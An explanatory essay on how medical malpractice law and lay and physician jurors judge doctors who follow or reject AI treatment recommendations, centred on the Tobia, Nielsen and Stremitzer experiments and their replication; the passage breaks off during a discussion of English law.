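# Alexander Stremitzer on AI Advice and the Medical Standard of Care

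## The medical standard of care and the argument that it discourages following AI

Medical malpractice law lets patients claim compensation for injuries caused by a doctor's negligence, and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine raises a new kind of case. Suppose a hospital routinely runs its patients' files through an AI system, and the system recommends an unusual dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or rejects it, and she comes to harm. Was the doctor negligent, and does the answer depend on which choice the doctor made?

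*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) opens with this case and reports an experiment on how laypeople judge such doctors. Alexander Stremitzer, a lawyer and economist, told Buvat, Herrmann and colleagues in *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia* (2021) that he runs a group at ETH Zurich that experiments on legal institutions. Kevin Tobia, of Georgetown Law, has a background in law, philosophy and experimental cognitive science. Aileen Nielsen, a US-trained lawyer who had also studied physics and anthropology, then belonged to Stremitzer's group.

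Surgeons worry both about following AI advice and about ignoring it. A 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, leaves open whether a surgeon is negligent for following a flawed recommendation and whether a surgeon is negligent for ignoring a superior one.

### What a patient has to prove

Malpractice belongs to tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful injury. In the United States this is largely state law (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*), so the wording of the rules varies, but the parts of a claim vary much less. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023) lists four: the doctor owed the patient a duty, the doctor breached that duty, the patient suffered an injury, and the breach caused the injury. The duty comes with the doctor-patient relationship,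 which even a phone call can create. To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that a doctor using ordinary care could have foreseen an injury of that kind. The required level of proof is only a probability above 50 percent.

Most of the argument about AI concerns breach. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. Most suits settle, but in those that reach trial, a jury of laypeople usually decides whether the doctor met that standard.

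Jurors cannot set the standard of care themselves. In New Jersey, for instance, judges instruct them that they ordinarily must learn standard medical practice from expert witnesses rather than rely on common knowledge, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). The classic exception is a sponge left inside a patient, which jurors can recognize as a mistake without an expert. Each side hires and pays its own expert, so the jury often has to choose between two rival accounts of good medicine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), by Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues including Stremitzer, Tobia and Nielsen, explains that German courts instead routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

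### Custom and the reasonable physician

The traditional measure of the standard of care is custom, meaning what doctors in the field ordinarily do. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer, summarized this test for Medical Economics (2025) as "What do most doctors do?"

This privilege is unusual. In other negligence cases, a defendant's compliance with the practice of the trade is only some evidence of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand explained why in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked equipment for receiving storm warnings, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The same rule once applied to doctors. Peters, in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), describes how they gained their exemption as their social standing rose in the twentieth century. Defenders of the exemption argued that lay jurors should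 not condemn a method that doctors widely follow, and that courts could trust doctors to put patients ahead of their own income. A 2017 Wisconsin decision took this idea about as far as it can go, stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

Many states have moved to a "reasonable physician" test. The jury still hears experts, but it compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable physician would have done, which may differ from what most physicians do. In a review published in 2000, Peters found such language in roughly forty percent of states. According to a memorandum he now cites, a majority have similar pattern jury instructions. He thinks a precise count is virtually impossible, because the language in many states is confusing or contradictory, and because trial judges in states that nominally follow custom often let experts testify that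 care was "acceptable" without saying how common it was.

The two tests usually lead to the same result, since most doctors are competent most of the time. But they can differ, and courts have occasionally gone beyond both. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), an ophthalmologist had not tested a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, and she went blind. Eye specialists did not routinely screen patients under 40, for whom the risk was one in 25,000. The Washington Supreme Court still found negligence because the test was inexpensive and harmless. The court substituted its own weighing of costs and benefits for any physician's judgment, and the decision has been poorly received since.

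The choice of test matters to a doctor considering an unusual recommendation from an AI. Peters argues that the custom test endangers doctors who adopt new methods before the rest of the profession, outside formal trials, and overprotects those who keep to obsolete ones. University physicians have often complained to him that it was safer to "stay in the pack". Peters is not a neutral observer, because he advised the drafters of the reform described below, but his point about innovators follows from the test itself. If doctors are judged by what most doctors do, the first to do anything else will not meet the standard.

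The respectable minority rule softens this. A doctor is not negligent if a respected minority of the profession would have done the same, even though most would not. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, discusses the example of a surgeon who uses an older tourniquet technique. The patient's expert testifies that the technique damages nerves and that surgeons now prefer others. There is no breach as long as a respectable minority of competent surgeons still uses it, but the result changes if the experts testify that the profession no longer regards it as acceptable. The defendant has to identify the second school of thought and produce evidence that it exists; the patient then has to persuade the jury that the approach is unacceptable. Nikolic objects that the rule protects a respectable minority that persists with a practice despite strong evidence of avoidable harm. The same problem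 could arise with medical AI if one group of doctors kept ignoring a system of proven value or kept trusting an unproven one.

### The 2024 Restatement

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practicing lawyers, approved its first restatement of malpractice law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Medical Malpractice*. A restatement sets out the rules that courts have developed and, to some extent, those that its drafters think courts should adopt. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the level of skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in a comparable situation. That situation includes the state of medical knowledge and the treatments available at the time.

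Custom thus becomes evidence of the standard rather than the standard itself. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) write in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries can in some cases override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. On Nikolic's reading, the change also means that a doctor who tries a new method that colleagues consider reasonable no longer risks liability just because few others use it. But jurors cannot substitute their own idea of competence. Section 6 still requires a qualified expert to establish a breach, with narrow exceptions, and in one of its illustrations a patient without an expert loses on facts close to those of *Helling*.

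Section 6 also lets practice guidelines help doctors more than patients. A doctor can use compliance with an authoritative guideline as a defense, but a patient cannot prove a breach by pointing to a guideline alone. If a medical society endorsed a particular AI system in its guidelines, the endorsement would presumably help doctors who followed the system more than it would hurt doctors who ignored it.

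Courts in every US jurisdiction routinely cite restatements, as Balganesh (2022) notes in *Relying on Restatements*, but a restatement doesn't bind a state until that state's courts adopt it. New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis, and Healthcare Perspectives Blog had found no reported opinion examining the new Restatement as of March 2025. Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. An argument about AI that starts from custom is therefore still consistent with the law in much of the country.

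### Why the law might discourage following AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen made that argument in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in the medical journal JAMA, and Stremitzer and his coauthors set out to answer it. The argument has three premises.

The standard of care is the treatment that doctors would ordinarily give in a particular case. A doctor is liable only if they depart from it and injure the patient as a result. A doctor who follows it is therefore not liable, even when it turns out to be the wrong treatment for that patient.

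The distinctive value of AI is in advice that departs from standard care. A system that always agreed with the doctor could still save time or supply supporting material. But a system that is better than doctors at some task, such as choosing a dose, must sometimes give different answers from theirs, and those are the cases where it can improve the outcome.

The remaining premise is that doctors respond to the threat of liability. A doctor who accepts a recommendation for nonstandard care takes on a legal risk that a doctor who rejects it avoids. The conclusion is that the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", as Ridley quotes the article in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Some patients would then miss better treatment. Hospitals would also have less reason to buy systems whose most valuable advice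 their doctors were likely to disregard.

The three scholars reasoned from general doctrine because there was essentially no case law on medical AI. Disputes have since begun to appear, at least in England. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use is a possible factor.

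The legal changes described above most affect the premise about standard care. Under a reasonable physician test, or under section 5, standard care is strong but not conclusive evidence for the doctor, and nonstandard care is not a breach if competent peers would accept it. These changes weaken the argument but do not defeat it. According to the Restatement's own commentary, the old and new formulations "do not differ in substance" in the ordinary case, and a doctor who has to find an expert to defend an unusual dose is still in a weaker position than one who gave the usual dose.

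### The eight scenarios

The 2019 article worked through eight scenarios, formed by combining three yes-or-no facts: whether the AI system recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is correct for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Price, Gerke and Cohen later illustrated them with two invented migraine drugs. Oldrug is standard care and has moderate side effects. Newdrug is approved only for cancer patients. Observational studies suggest that it reduces migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe, and the profession discourages its use for migraine. In this simplified example, the doctor prescribes one of the two drugs, and the right one heals the patient while the wrong one injures her.

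| Scenario | AI recommends | Advice correct? | Doctor's response | Drug given | Patient | Doctor liable under existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Yes | Follows | Oldrug | Healed | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Yes | Rejects | Newdrug | Injured | Probably |
| 3 | Oldrug | No | Follows | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not |
| 4 | Oldrug | No | Rejects | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Yes | Follows | Newdrug | Healed | No |
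| 6 (may change) | Newdrug | Yes | Rejects | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not |
| 7 (may change) | Newdrug | No | Follows | Newdrug | Injured | Probably |
| 8 | Newdrug | No | Rejects | Oldrug | Healed | No |

Four of the scenarios end without an injury, so there is no claim. In the other four, on this account, liability under existing law depends entirely on which drug the doctor gave, not on what the AI system recommended. A doctor who gave Newdrug would probably be liable, and one who gave Oldrug probably would not.

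Price, Gerke and Cohen expected that scenarios 6 and 7 were the most likely to change. In scenario 6, the system correctly recommends Newdrug, but the doctor rejects the advice and prescribes Oldrug, and the patient is harmed as a result. Today the doctor can defend that choice as standard care. If following AI advice became part of the standard of care, ignoring it could itself be a breach. In scenario 7, the system wrongly recommends Newdrug and the doctor follows the advice. Today that doctor risks liability, but if the standard changed in the same way, the doctor could argue that competent colleagues also follow such advice.

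They thought scenario 7 would change sooner, and the respectable minority rule explains why. A doctor who follows the AI system is protected once a respectable minority of the profession does the same, whereas a doctor who ignores it can be faulted only once the older practice has lost even its respectable minority, which could take a very long time. (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, who worry about doctors coming to rely on machines too much, take that more distant prospect seriously.) In the meantime, the first doctors to follow nonstandard advice carry most of the risk. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the shift to happen one application at a time, aided by regulatory approval and the recommendations of medical societies, with courts still asking what competent physicians do. Even then, doctors would not be expected to follow AI blindly. A doctor who gave a pregnant woman a large dose of thalidomide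 for mild nausea could hardly use the computer's recommendation as a defense.

Stremitzer granted that the law could work as Price, Gerke and Cohen described. But he told Buvat and colleagues that he and his coauthors also saw an opposing effect, "namely that AI advice may increasingly be viewed as the new standard". Price, Gerke and Cohen had allowed for something similar when they warned physicians that the law might change quickly. They looked for the change mainly in what doctors do, whereas Stremitzer looked for it in jurors and thought it might already have begun. He called how the legal system weighs the two effects "partly an empirical question". Because there were few court decisions to observe, he and his coauthors put the question to a sample of American adults.

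## Why Stremitzer says AI advice can shield a doctor

Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020. They recruited participants through Lucid, a supplier of online survey samples, and matched them to the US adult population by age, race and sex. They analyzed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who completed the survey, after removing 693 who failed comprehension questions about the case and 11 for other reasons, such as taking the survey twice.

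The researchers took the ovarian cancer case from Price, Gerke and Cohen, who wrote it without knowing what it would later be used to test. This left the researchers less room to write a story that suited their hypothesis. The AI system, Oncology-AI, has all the relevant regulatory approvals. In two versions of the story, it recommends the standard dose of the chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks. In the other two, it recommends 4,500 mg, five times as much. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version.

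Each participant read one randomly chosen version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. All four versions end in harm, so they match the four scenarios in the 2019 article that end in an injury.

### Four models of how jurors might judge

The researchers started from four models of what laypeople might care about.

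On the follow-AI model, jurors blame doctors for rejecting the system's advice, whatever the treatment, so a doctor worried about liability should always accept it. On the follow-standard-care model, which is how Price, Gerke and Cohen described the law, jurors look only at the dose, so the doctor should give the standard 900 mg regardless of what the system recommends. On the follow-both model, jurors give credit both for accepting the advice and for providing standard care. Accepting standard advice is then clearly the safest choice, but when the advice is nonstandard, the doctor can get credit for only one of the two. On the discretionary model, neither factor matters much, and jurors leave the decision to the doctor.

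Tobia and colleagues registered their prediction of the follow-both pattern before collecting data. The table lists the four predictions beside the average ratings from 2020 and from a 2023 replication.

| | Accepts standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice | Rejects standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose given | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg |
| Scenario in the 2019 article | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
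| Follow-AI model | High | High | Low | Low |
| Follow-standard-care model | High | Low | High | Low |
| Follow-both model | Highest | Middle | Middle | Lowest |
| Discretionary model | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Average rating, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| Average rating, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |

The 2020 ratings fit the follow-both model best. With standard advice, the doctor who accepted it scored 1.90 points (1.14 standard deviations) higher than the doctor who rejected it. With nonstandard advice, the doctor who accepted it scored only 0.54 points higher. The researchers had predicted that this second gap would be smaller than half a standard deviation, and an equivalence test supported the prediction. But the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the threshold was fairly generous, at almost 0.9 points.

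The two middle ratings fit the doctrinal argument poorly. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought the doctor in scenario 7 more likely to be liable than the doctor in scenario 6, but participants ranked the two the other way round. They thought better of a doctor who gave five times the usual dose because the system recommended it than of one who kept to the usual dose. Tobia told Buvat and colleagues that he and his coauthors had expected current law to favor standard care. The 2019 article had foreseen a shift toward AI advice, and Tobia said of this shift that "we are actually a bit further down that line than expected".

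Participants also rated whether most physicians would have made the same decision, which is closer to the custom test, and their ratings followed the same pattern. Tobia and colleagues inferred that their findings carry over to custom-based standards, and they predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common in medicine. This part of the study was exploratory. Ordinary adults also know little about what most oncologists do, so their answers may reflect their assumptions more than any custom a court would recognize.

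### The 2023 replication

Tacconelli and colleagues gave the same case to a new sample of US adults in 2023 and published the results in September 2026. They also tested German laypeople and physicians. The US analysis covers the 1,202 of 2,291 participants who finished the survey and passed its attention checks.

The four versions ranked in the same order, and accepting standard advice again scored significantly higher than any other decision. With nonstandard advice, the gap between accepting and rejecting was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In an equivalence test, the range for that gap ran from 0.10 points in favor of rejecting to 0.36 points in favor of accepting.

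The differences were much smaller than in 2020, however. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, mostly because doctors who rejected the advice received higher ratings. Their average rose by 0.87 points for standard advice and 0.48 for nonstandard advice. Ratings for doctors who accepted the advice changed less, falling by 0.32 for standard advice and rising by 0.07 for nonstandard advice.

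The two surveys differ too much to support the inference that Americans had become more comfortable with doctors who overrule AI. In 2020, participants judged what a "reasonable physician" could have done. In 2023, they imagined themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, learned it was undisputed that the treatment had caused the harm, and rated their agreement with a statement about what "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have done. Some people may find that statement easier to agree with. The researchers also switched to a different supplier of participants, Cint.

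Ternovski and Orr (2022), in *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020*, examined 152,967 responses collected between January 2020 and June 2021 and found that inattentive respondents had become significantly more common on Lucid, the supplier for the first experiment. People who barely read a case will rate all versions of it about the same, which shrinks any difference between the versions' ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues used another supplier and screened for attention, so inattention may not explain their smaller gaps. But the change in sample quality is another reason to treat the two studies as separate tests of the same pattern rather than as evidence of a trend over time.

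### Separating the two effects

Neither paper gives separate figures for how much participants cared about the AI advice and about standard care. The following calculation, which is not the researchers' own, derives them from the published averages.

In 2020, doctors who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice. This difference was the same for the standard dose (5.77 versus 4.55) and the nonstandard dose (5.09 versus 3.87). Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the nonstandard dose, both among those who accepted the advice (5.77 versus 5.09) and among those who rejected it (4.55 versus 3.87).

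The matching differences mean that the two effects add, with no extra reward for achieving both and no extra penalty for achieving neither. This also explains why Tobia and colleagues found no effect of whether the system recommended standard or nonstandard care (P = 0.95). The only dose that mattered to participants was the one the doctor gave.

A doctor who accepts standard advice therefore gets both credits, and a doctor who rejects it gets neither:

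1.22 + 0.68 = 1.90

With nonstandard advice the doctor has to choose between them. Accepting gains the credit for following the AI and loses the credit for standard care:

1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54

The same subtraction for 2023 gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care. These two values add up to 0.71 for standard advice and differ by 0.13 for nonstandard advice. The interval for each separate comparison is wide. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, for instance, the interval for the value of following the AI runs from 0.16 to 0.67.

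Between the two studies, the AI effect shrank by about two thirds and the standard-care effect by more than half. If people had only lost some confidence in AI, they should have valued standard care as much as before. Because both effects shrank, a less sensitive measurement seems more likely, though these data cannot confirm it.

The calculation also indicates that the finding is sturdier for standard advice than for nonstandard advice. The advantage of accepting standard advice is the sum of two effects, so it remains as long as jurors care about either factor. For nonstandard advice, the advantage is the difference between two effects of similar size, and it could easily change sign. If something at a trial, such as a persuasive expert, made standard care count for more than the AI's recommendation, rejecting nonstandard advice would become the safer choice. This weakens the reply to Price,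 Gerke and Cohen, whose worry was about nonstandard advice.

Tobia and colleagues tested whether the same averages could come from two groups of participants, one that cared only about whether the doctor followed the AI and another that cared only about whether the treatment was standard. If so, ratings should split into two clusters where the factors conflict, as when a doctor accepts nonstandard advice. In all four versions, the ratings formed a single cluster. The researchers also asked participants how important each factor had been to them, and 77 percent rated both at or above the midpoint of the scale.

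This makes two sharply opposed camps unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against milder ones. Two groups of equal size, each with ratings that follow a bell curve, produce two visible peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and ratings in this experiment varied a good deal. People's after-the-fact reports of their own reasons are also not very reliable. Still, the simplest reading of both results is that most participants gave some weight to each factor.

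### What the shield is

Nielsen told Buvat and colleagues that accepting standard advice creates "a relatively strong shield against liability". *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, 2023), an early summary of the replication, describes a "shielding effect" that disappears when the advice is nonstandard. "Shield" can easily suggest more than the experiments support, so here it means only that, once harm has occurred, a doctor who accepted AI advice has a lower risk of liability than one who rejected it.

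This compares two doctors who received the same advice, and it doesn't mean that the doctor who accepted it is safe from liability. Many people could have thought the decision unreasonable even with an average rating of 5.77 out of 7, and neither study converts ratings into a probability of losing a lawsuit.

Doctors' organizations use the word "shield" for a much stronger protection. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state laws protecting physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association wants manufacturers and vendors to be responsible instead, and possibly health systems that require doctors to use the products. Such laws would give doctors legal immunity, whereas the shield in Stremitzer's research only affects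 how people judge the case, so a patient could still sue and win.

A doctor's overall risk of liability is the chance of harming the patient multiplied by the chance of being found liable if harm occurs, and the experiments address only the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that juries would find doctors liable in 20 percent of harmful cases where the doctor accepted AI advice and in 40 percent where the doctor rejected it. A doctor who is fairly sure that the advice is wrong might put the chance of harm at 30 percent if she accepts it and 10 percent if she rejects it. Her overall risk is then 6 percent for accepting and 4 percent for rejecting, so she should reject the advice even though accepting it would make liability less likely if harm occurred.

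Stremitzer likewise told Buvat and colleagues that "if there is no harm there is no liability". His practical advice in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* followed from this point. He said doctors should accept standard AI advice unless they have a strong sense that it is wrong. When the advice is nonstandard, they should use their best judgment but accept it if in doubt.

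The replication supports the first piece of advice better than the second. In 2020, a doctor with no view of her own had a modest reason to accept nonstandard advice, worth 0.54 points, but by 2023 that reason had almost disappeared. Tacconelli and colleagues, including Stremitzer, now conclude only that the law leaves doctors free to use discretion when the advice is nonstandard. This conclusion still answers Price, Gerke and Cohen, but it is more modest than "when in doubt, accept".

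### Hindsight, exclusions and the missing comparison

Every version ends in harm, so the advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. The 1.22-point advantage of following the AI therefore reflects both respect for the system's recommendation and hindsight about a doctor who ignored advice that would have spared the patient.

Tobia and colleagues pointed this out themselves and concluded that participants did not seem strongly averse to AI. In earlier psychological research, people tended to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but here the two highest-rated decisions were the ones in which the doctor had followed a mistaken algorithm. The inference is fair for doctors who accepted the AI's advice, but hindsight could still explain much of why participants gave low ratings to those who rejected it.

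Research in radiology offers some support for this. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had disagreed with the radiologist than when it had agreed, and that fewer ruled against the radiologist when told the system's error rate. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, had earlier told Medicine@Brown (2025) that the error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability". Jurors who see such figures presumably keep in mind that the doctor could not have known in advance whether the system was right.

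This problem is minor for predicting lawsuits, since a patient who sues a doctor for rejecting AI advice will normally argue that the advice was right. When only two doses are available, a doctor who rejects the AI's dose and chooses wrongly must have rejected good advice. But real doctors have more than two options, and one might reject a bad recommendation and then choose a different bad treatment. Neither experiment includes such a doctor. If hindsight accounts for much of the 1.22 points, jurors would treat this doctor more leniently than the averages imply.

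The removal of participants raises a more technical doubt. The comprehension questions were about the case itself, and some versions of it were apparently harder to follow than others. Among participants whose doctor accepted the advice, 401 remained in the standard-advice group and 360 in the nonstandard-advice group. Among those whose doctor rejected it, only 311 and 284 remained. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed about 22 percent of the largest group and 45 percent of the smallest, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

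Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that dropping people based on something the experiment may have affected can distort its results. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and uneven removal can undo that. If careful readers are also harsher judges, for example, the people left in the rejection groups would be unusually harsh, and the doctors who rejected the advice would look worse than they should. Tobia and colleagues report that their results hold when they keep everyone in. This largely answers the objection for the overall pattern, but is less reassuring about the exact size of the gaps used in the calculation above.

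Neither study included a doctor who had no AI advice, so neither can show how much of the difference in ratings is protection for accepting the advice and how much is blame for rejecting it. The missing comparison is a doctor who gives the standard 900 mg dose at a hospital without Oncology-AI. If participants in 2020 would have rated her 5.77, the same as the doctor who accepted standard advice, then accepting it brought no protection, and the whole 1.22-point difference is added blame for going against the AI. If they would have rated her 4.55, the same as the doctor who gave that dose against the system's advice, then rejecting the advice added no blame, and the whole difference is protection. Her rating could also fall between those two values or outside them.

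Tobia and colleagues said explicitly that their study therefore does not cover doctors who receive no AI advice, and that hospitals should not take it as a reason to avoid these systems. Calling the effect a shield emphasizes that following AI advice protects doctors, but the numbers fit equally well with the reading that rejecting it puts them at risk. Herrmann, a nuclear medicine physician who interviewed the researchers with Buvat, read the result the second way: "if you do not follow an AI, you are screwed!"

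## Whether jurors' views predict who is held liable

Price, Gerke and Cohen replied to the 2020 experiment in a commentary published alongside it. They thought the study was well designed and conceded that AI advice might already be closer to the standard of care than they had supposed. But they doubted that the opinions of individual laypeople could predict which doctors would lose in court. Most malpractice claims end without a verdict, and jurors who do reach one have first heard from experts and a judge and deliberated with each other.

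### Settlements and judges

Tobia and colleagues had already addressed the point about settlements. People who settle still bargain based on what a jury would probably have done, so a finding about jurors is also relevant to how much a claim is worth. Price, Gerke and Cohen accepted this.

The judge is a bigger obstacle, because a judge can rule for the doctor without a trial if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this to the doctor who rejects nonstandard advice and gives the usual 900 mg. Participants in 2020 gave this doctor the second-lowest rating of the four. But if nobody disputes that 900 mg is standard care, the judge would probably rule for the doctor, and the jurors' preference for the AI's dose would not matter. The reply about settlements doesn't help here, because a patient whose claim a judge is likely to dismiss has little to bargain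 with, however sympathetic a jury might have been.

This objection affects Stremitzer's argument about nonstandard advice much more than the argument about standard advice. Suppose the standard dose is beyond dispute. When the AI system recommends that dose, a doctor who accepts can win without a trial, while a doctor who rejects it and gives 4,500 mg has to face the jurors who rated her lowest. Accepting is still safer, but because the dose is standard, not because the AI recommended it. When the system recommends 4,500 mg, the doctor who rejects the advice can win without a trial, and the doctor who accepts it cannot. The small preference for accepting that appeared in 2020 would then matter very little, so the judge's role revives the original worry about nonstandard advice.

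The standard of care is not always that clear. Price, Gerke and Cohen acknowledged that opposing experts often disagree about it, and a single expert can be enough to get a case to trial. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, considered the case of a doctor who followed a weight-loss software program. Following its plan, she prescribed Cytomel to a patient who had already been taking another weight-loss drug, phendimetrazine. The patient died within fifteen days. Her husband's medical expert, a cardiologist, blamed the combination of drugs. He also said that the doctor had not taken a full history and that the patient did not meet the program's own criteria for medication.

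The trial court excluded this expert, and the case failed because the husband had no other expert evidence. The appeal judges decided that the cardiologist was qualified and sent the case to trial. They added that he did not need to understand the software, since he was criticizing the drugs it recommended. The decision is not binding in other cases, but it suggests how the patient in the chemotherapy example could get her case to a jury. She would need an oncologist willing to testify that a competent doctor would have taken Oncology-AI's advice.

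Even that might not be enough, because the respectable minority rule protects doctors who keep to older practice, as Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out again in their reply. Her expert would also have to say that the usual dose was no longer acceptable.

The participants' ratings of what "most physicians" would do don't remove this obstacle, because a judge learns what the custom is from experts. The ratings do fit earlier research suggesting that people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what they think is common, and they help predict what jurors would do under a custom test.

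### From one juror to a verdict

Before jurors decide a case, they receive instructions on the law and deliberate. Price, Gerke and Cohen saw no reliable way to predict a jury's verdict from its members' separate opinions, although the median juror's view tends to predict the size of an award. They called these standard criticisms of mock-juror research and said Tobia and colleagues had not overclaimed.

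Tobia and colleagues had listed similar limits. They expected that at a real trial one expert would defend taking the AI's advice and another would oppose it, and they suggested testing whether laypeople tend to side with the expert who favors AI. The answer matters most for nonstandard advice, where the gap between accepting and rejecting it was small. The 2023 replication was only slightly closer to a trial, since its participants still read a short story alone.

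The radiology research led by Michael Bernstein comes closer to measuring liability, because its mock jurors chose a side instead of rating a decision on a seven-point scale. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged, and 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient, as Bettelheim reports. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the system had flagged, and 78.7 percent did. Both shares were higher than when the system had agreed with the radiologist, so the disadvantage of having gone against a correct AI system also appears when jurors choose a side. But both cases involved missed diagnoses, so they provide no evidence about a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from standard treatment.

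In 2024, Price, Gerke and Cohen returned to the experiment in a handbook chapter. They argued that what doctors do will matter more to the law than what laypeople think, which suggests that it would be more useful to survey doctors. They also thought that the shift in lay opinion might be an early sign of a change in medical practice, which could come sooner than one would expect.

### The test in Germany

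Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed doctors in Germany, which they chose because its courts rely heavily on appointed experts. Between 2023 and 2024, they recruited physicians at four university hospitals, in Augsburg, Cologne, Berlin and Mainz, and asked them to judge the chemotherapy case as if they were the medical expert in the patient's lawsuit. The analysis covers 248 of the 387 who took part. The researchers also surveyed German laypeople to help separate the effect of being a doctor from the effect of being German, and included 1,358 of them in the analysis.

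| Average rating | Accepts standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice | Rejects standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The same calculation as for the American samples separates the effect of following the AI from that of giving standard care. German physicians rated doctors who gave the standard dose 0.24 points higher if they had followed the AI (6.03 versus 5.79). For doctors who gave the nonstandard dose, the difference was 0.76 points (6.07 versus 5.31). On average, following the AI raised ratings by 0.50 points, while giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.22. German laypeople gave more weight to standard care (0.33 points) than to following the AI (0.19).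 The American laypeople of 2023 were in between, at 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care.

If these figures are right, physicians are at least as willing as jurors to excuse a colleague who followed AI advice, so leaving the judgment to experts would not remove that protection from liability. Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that German law does not discourage doctors from accepting AI advice and might even encourage it.

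The sample of physicians is too small to support all of this. The physicians' preference for doctors who followed the AI was statistically significant (P = 0.01), but their preference for standard care was not (P = 0.23). Tacconelli and colleagues say the follow-both model describes the physicians best, but the follow-AI model, in which the dose doesn't matter, fits about as well. It is also unclear how the physicians compare with the other groups. The researchers found no significant difference between German physicians and American laypeople in how much they cared about accepting or rejecting the advice.

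The result for nonstandard advice is similarly imprecise. The physicians rated accepting it 0.28 points above rejecting it, and the researchers classed the two decisions as equivalent. But the interval for that gap ran from 0.12 points in favor of rejecting to 0.67 in favor of accepting, and the test counted any gap below about 0.7 points as equivalent. The physicians could easily have had a real preference for accepting that the test treated as equivalence.

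Ratings differed more between physicians and laypeople than within each group. The physicians' lowest average, 5.31, was higher than the German laypeople's highest, 5.24. On average, physicians' ratings were also 0.67 points above those of American laypeople. Who judges a claim against a doctor may therefore matter more than whether she took the AI's advice.

Few of these physicians are likely to serve as court experts. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may lack the specialist knowledge and courtroom experience that such experts usually have. The participants were unpaid and took part out of professional interest, so they may also have been more curious about AI than their colleagues. A court expert also works from the patient's records and has to give reasons. An oncologist who knew the drug might be much less forgiving of a dose five times the usual one than the average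 of 6.07 implies.

The German results are still relevant to American law, where expert witnesses are also doctors. If American physicians had similar views, a doctor who followed nonstandard advice should be able to find a credible expert to defend her, and perhaps show that a respectable minority of physicians agrees with her. Unlike jurors' sympathy, that support would help her before a judge. Confirming this would require a survey of American physicians, preferably one that asked about their own practice as well as an imaginary colleague's.

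### Whether popular or accurate advice creates a duty

Some legal scholars would object even if the ratings predicted verdicts perfectly. People may find it reasonable to follow an AI system, and the system may be more accurate than most doctors, but that doesn't mean the law requires anyone to follow it.

Berz (2026) develops this argument for English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under the basic test, from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Judges apply both tests without a jury, so laypeople's views have no direct role.

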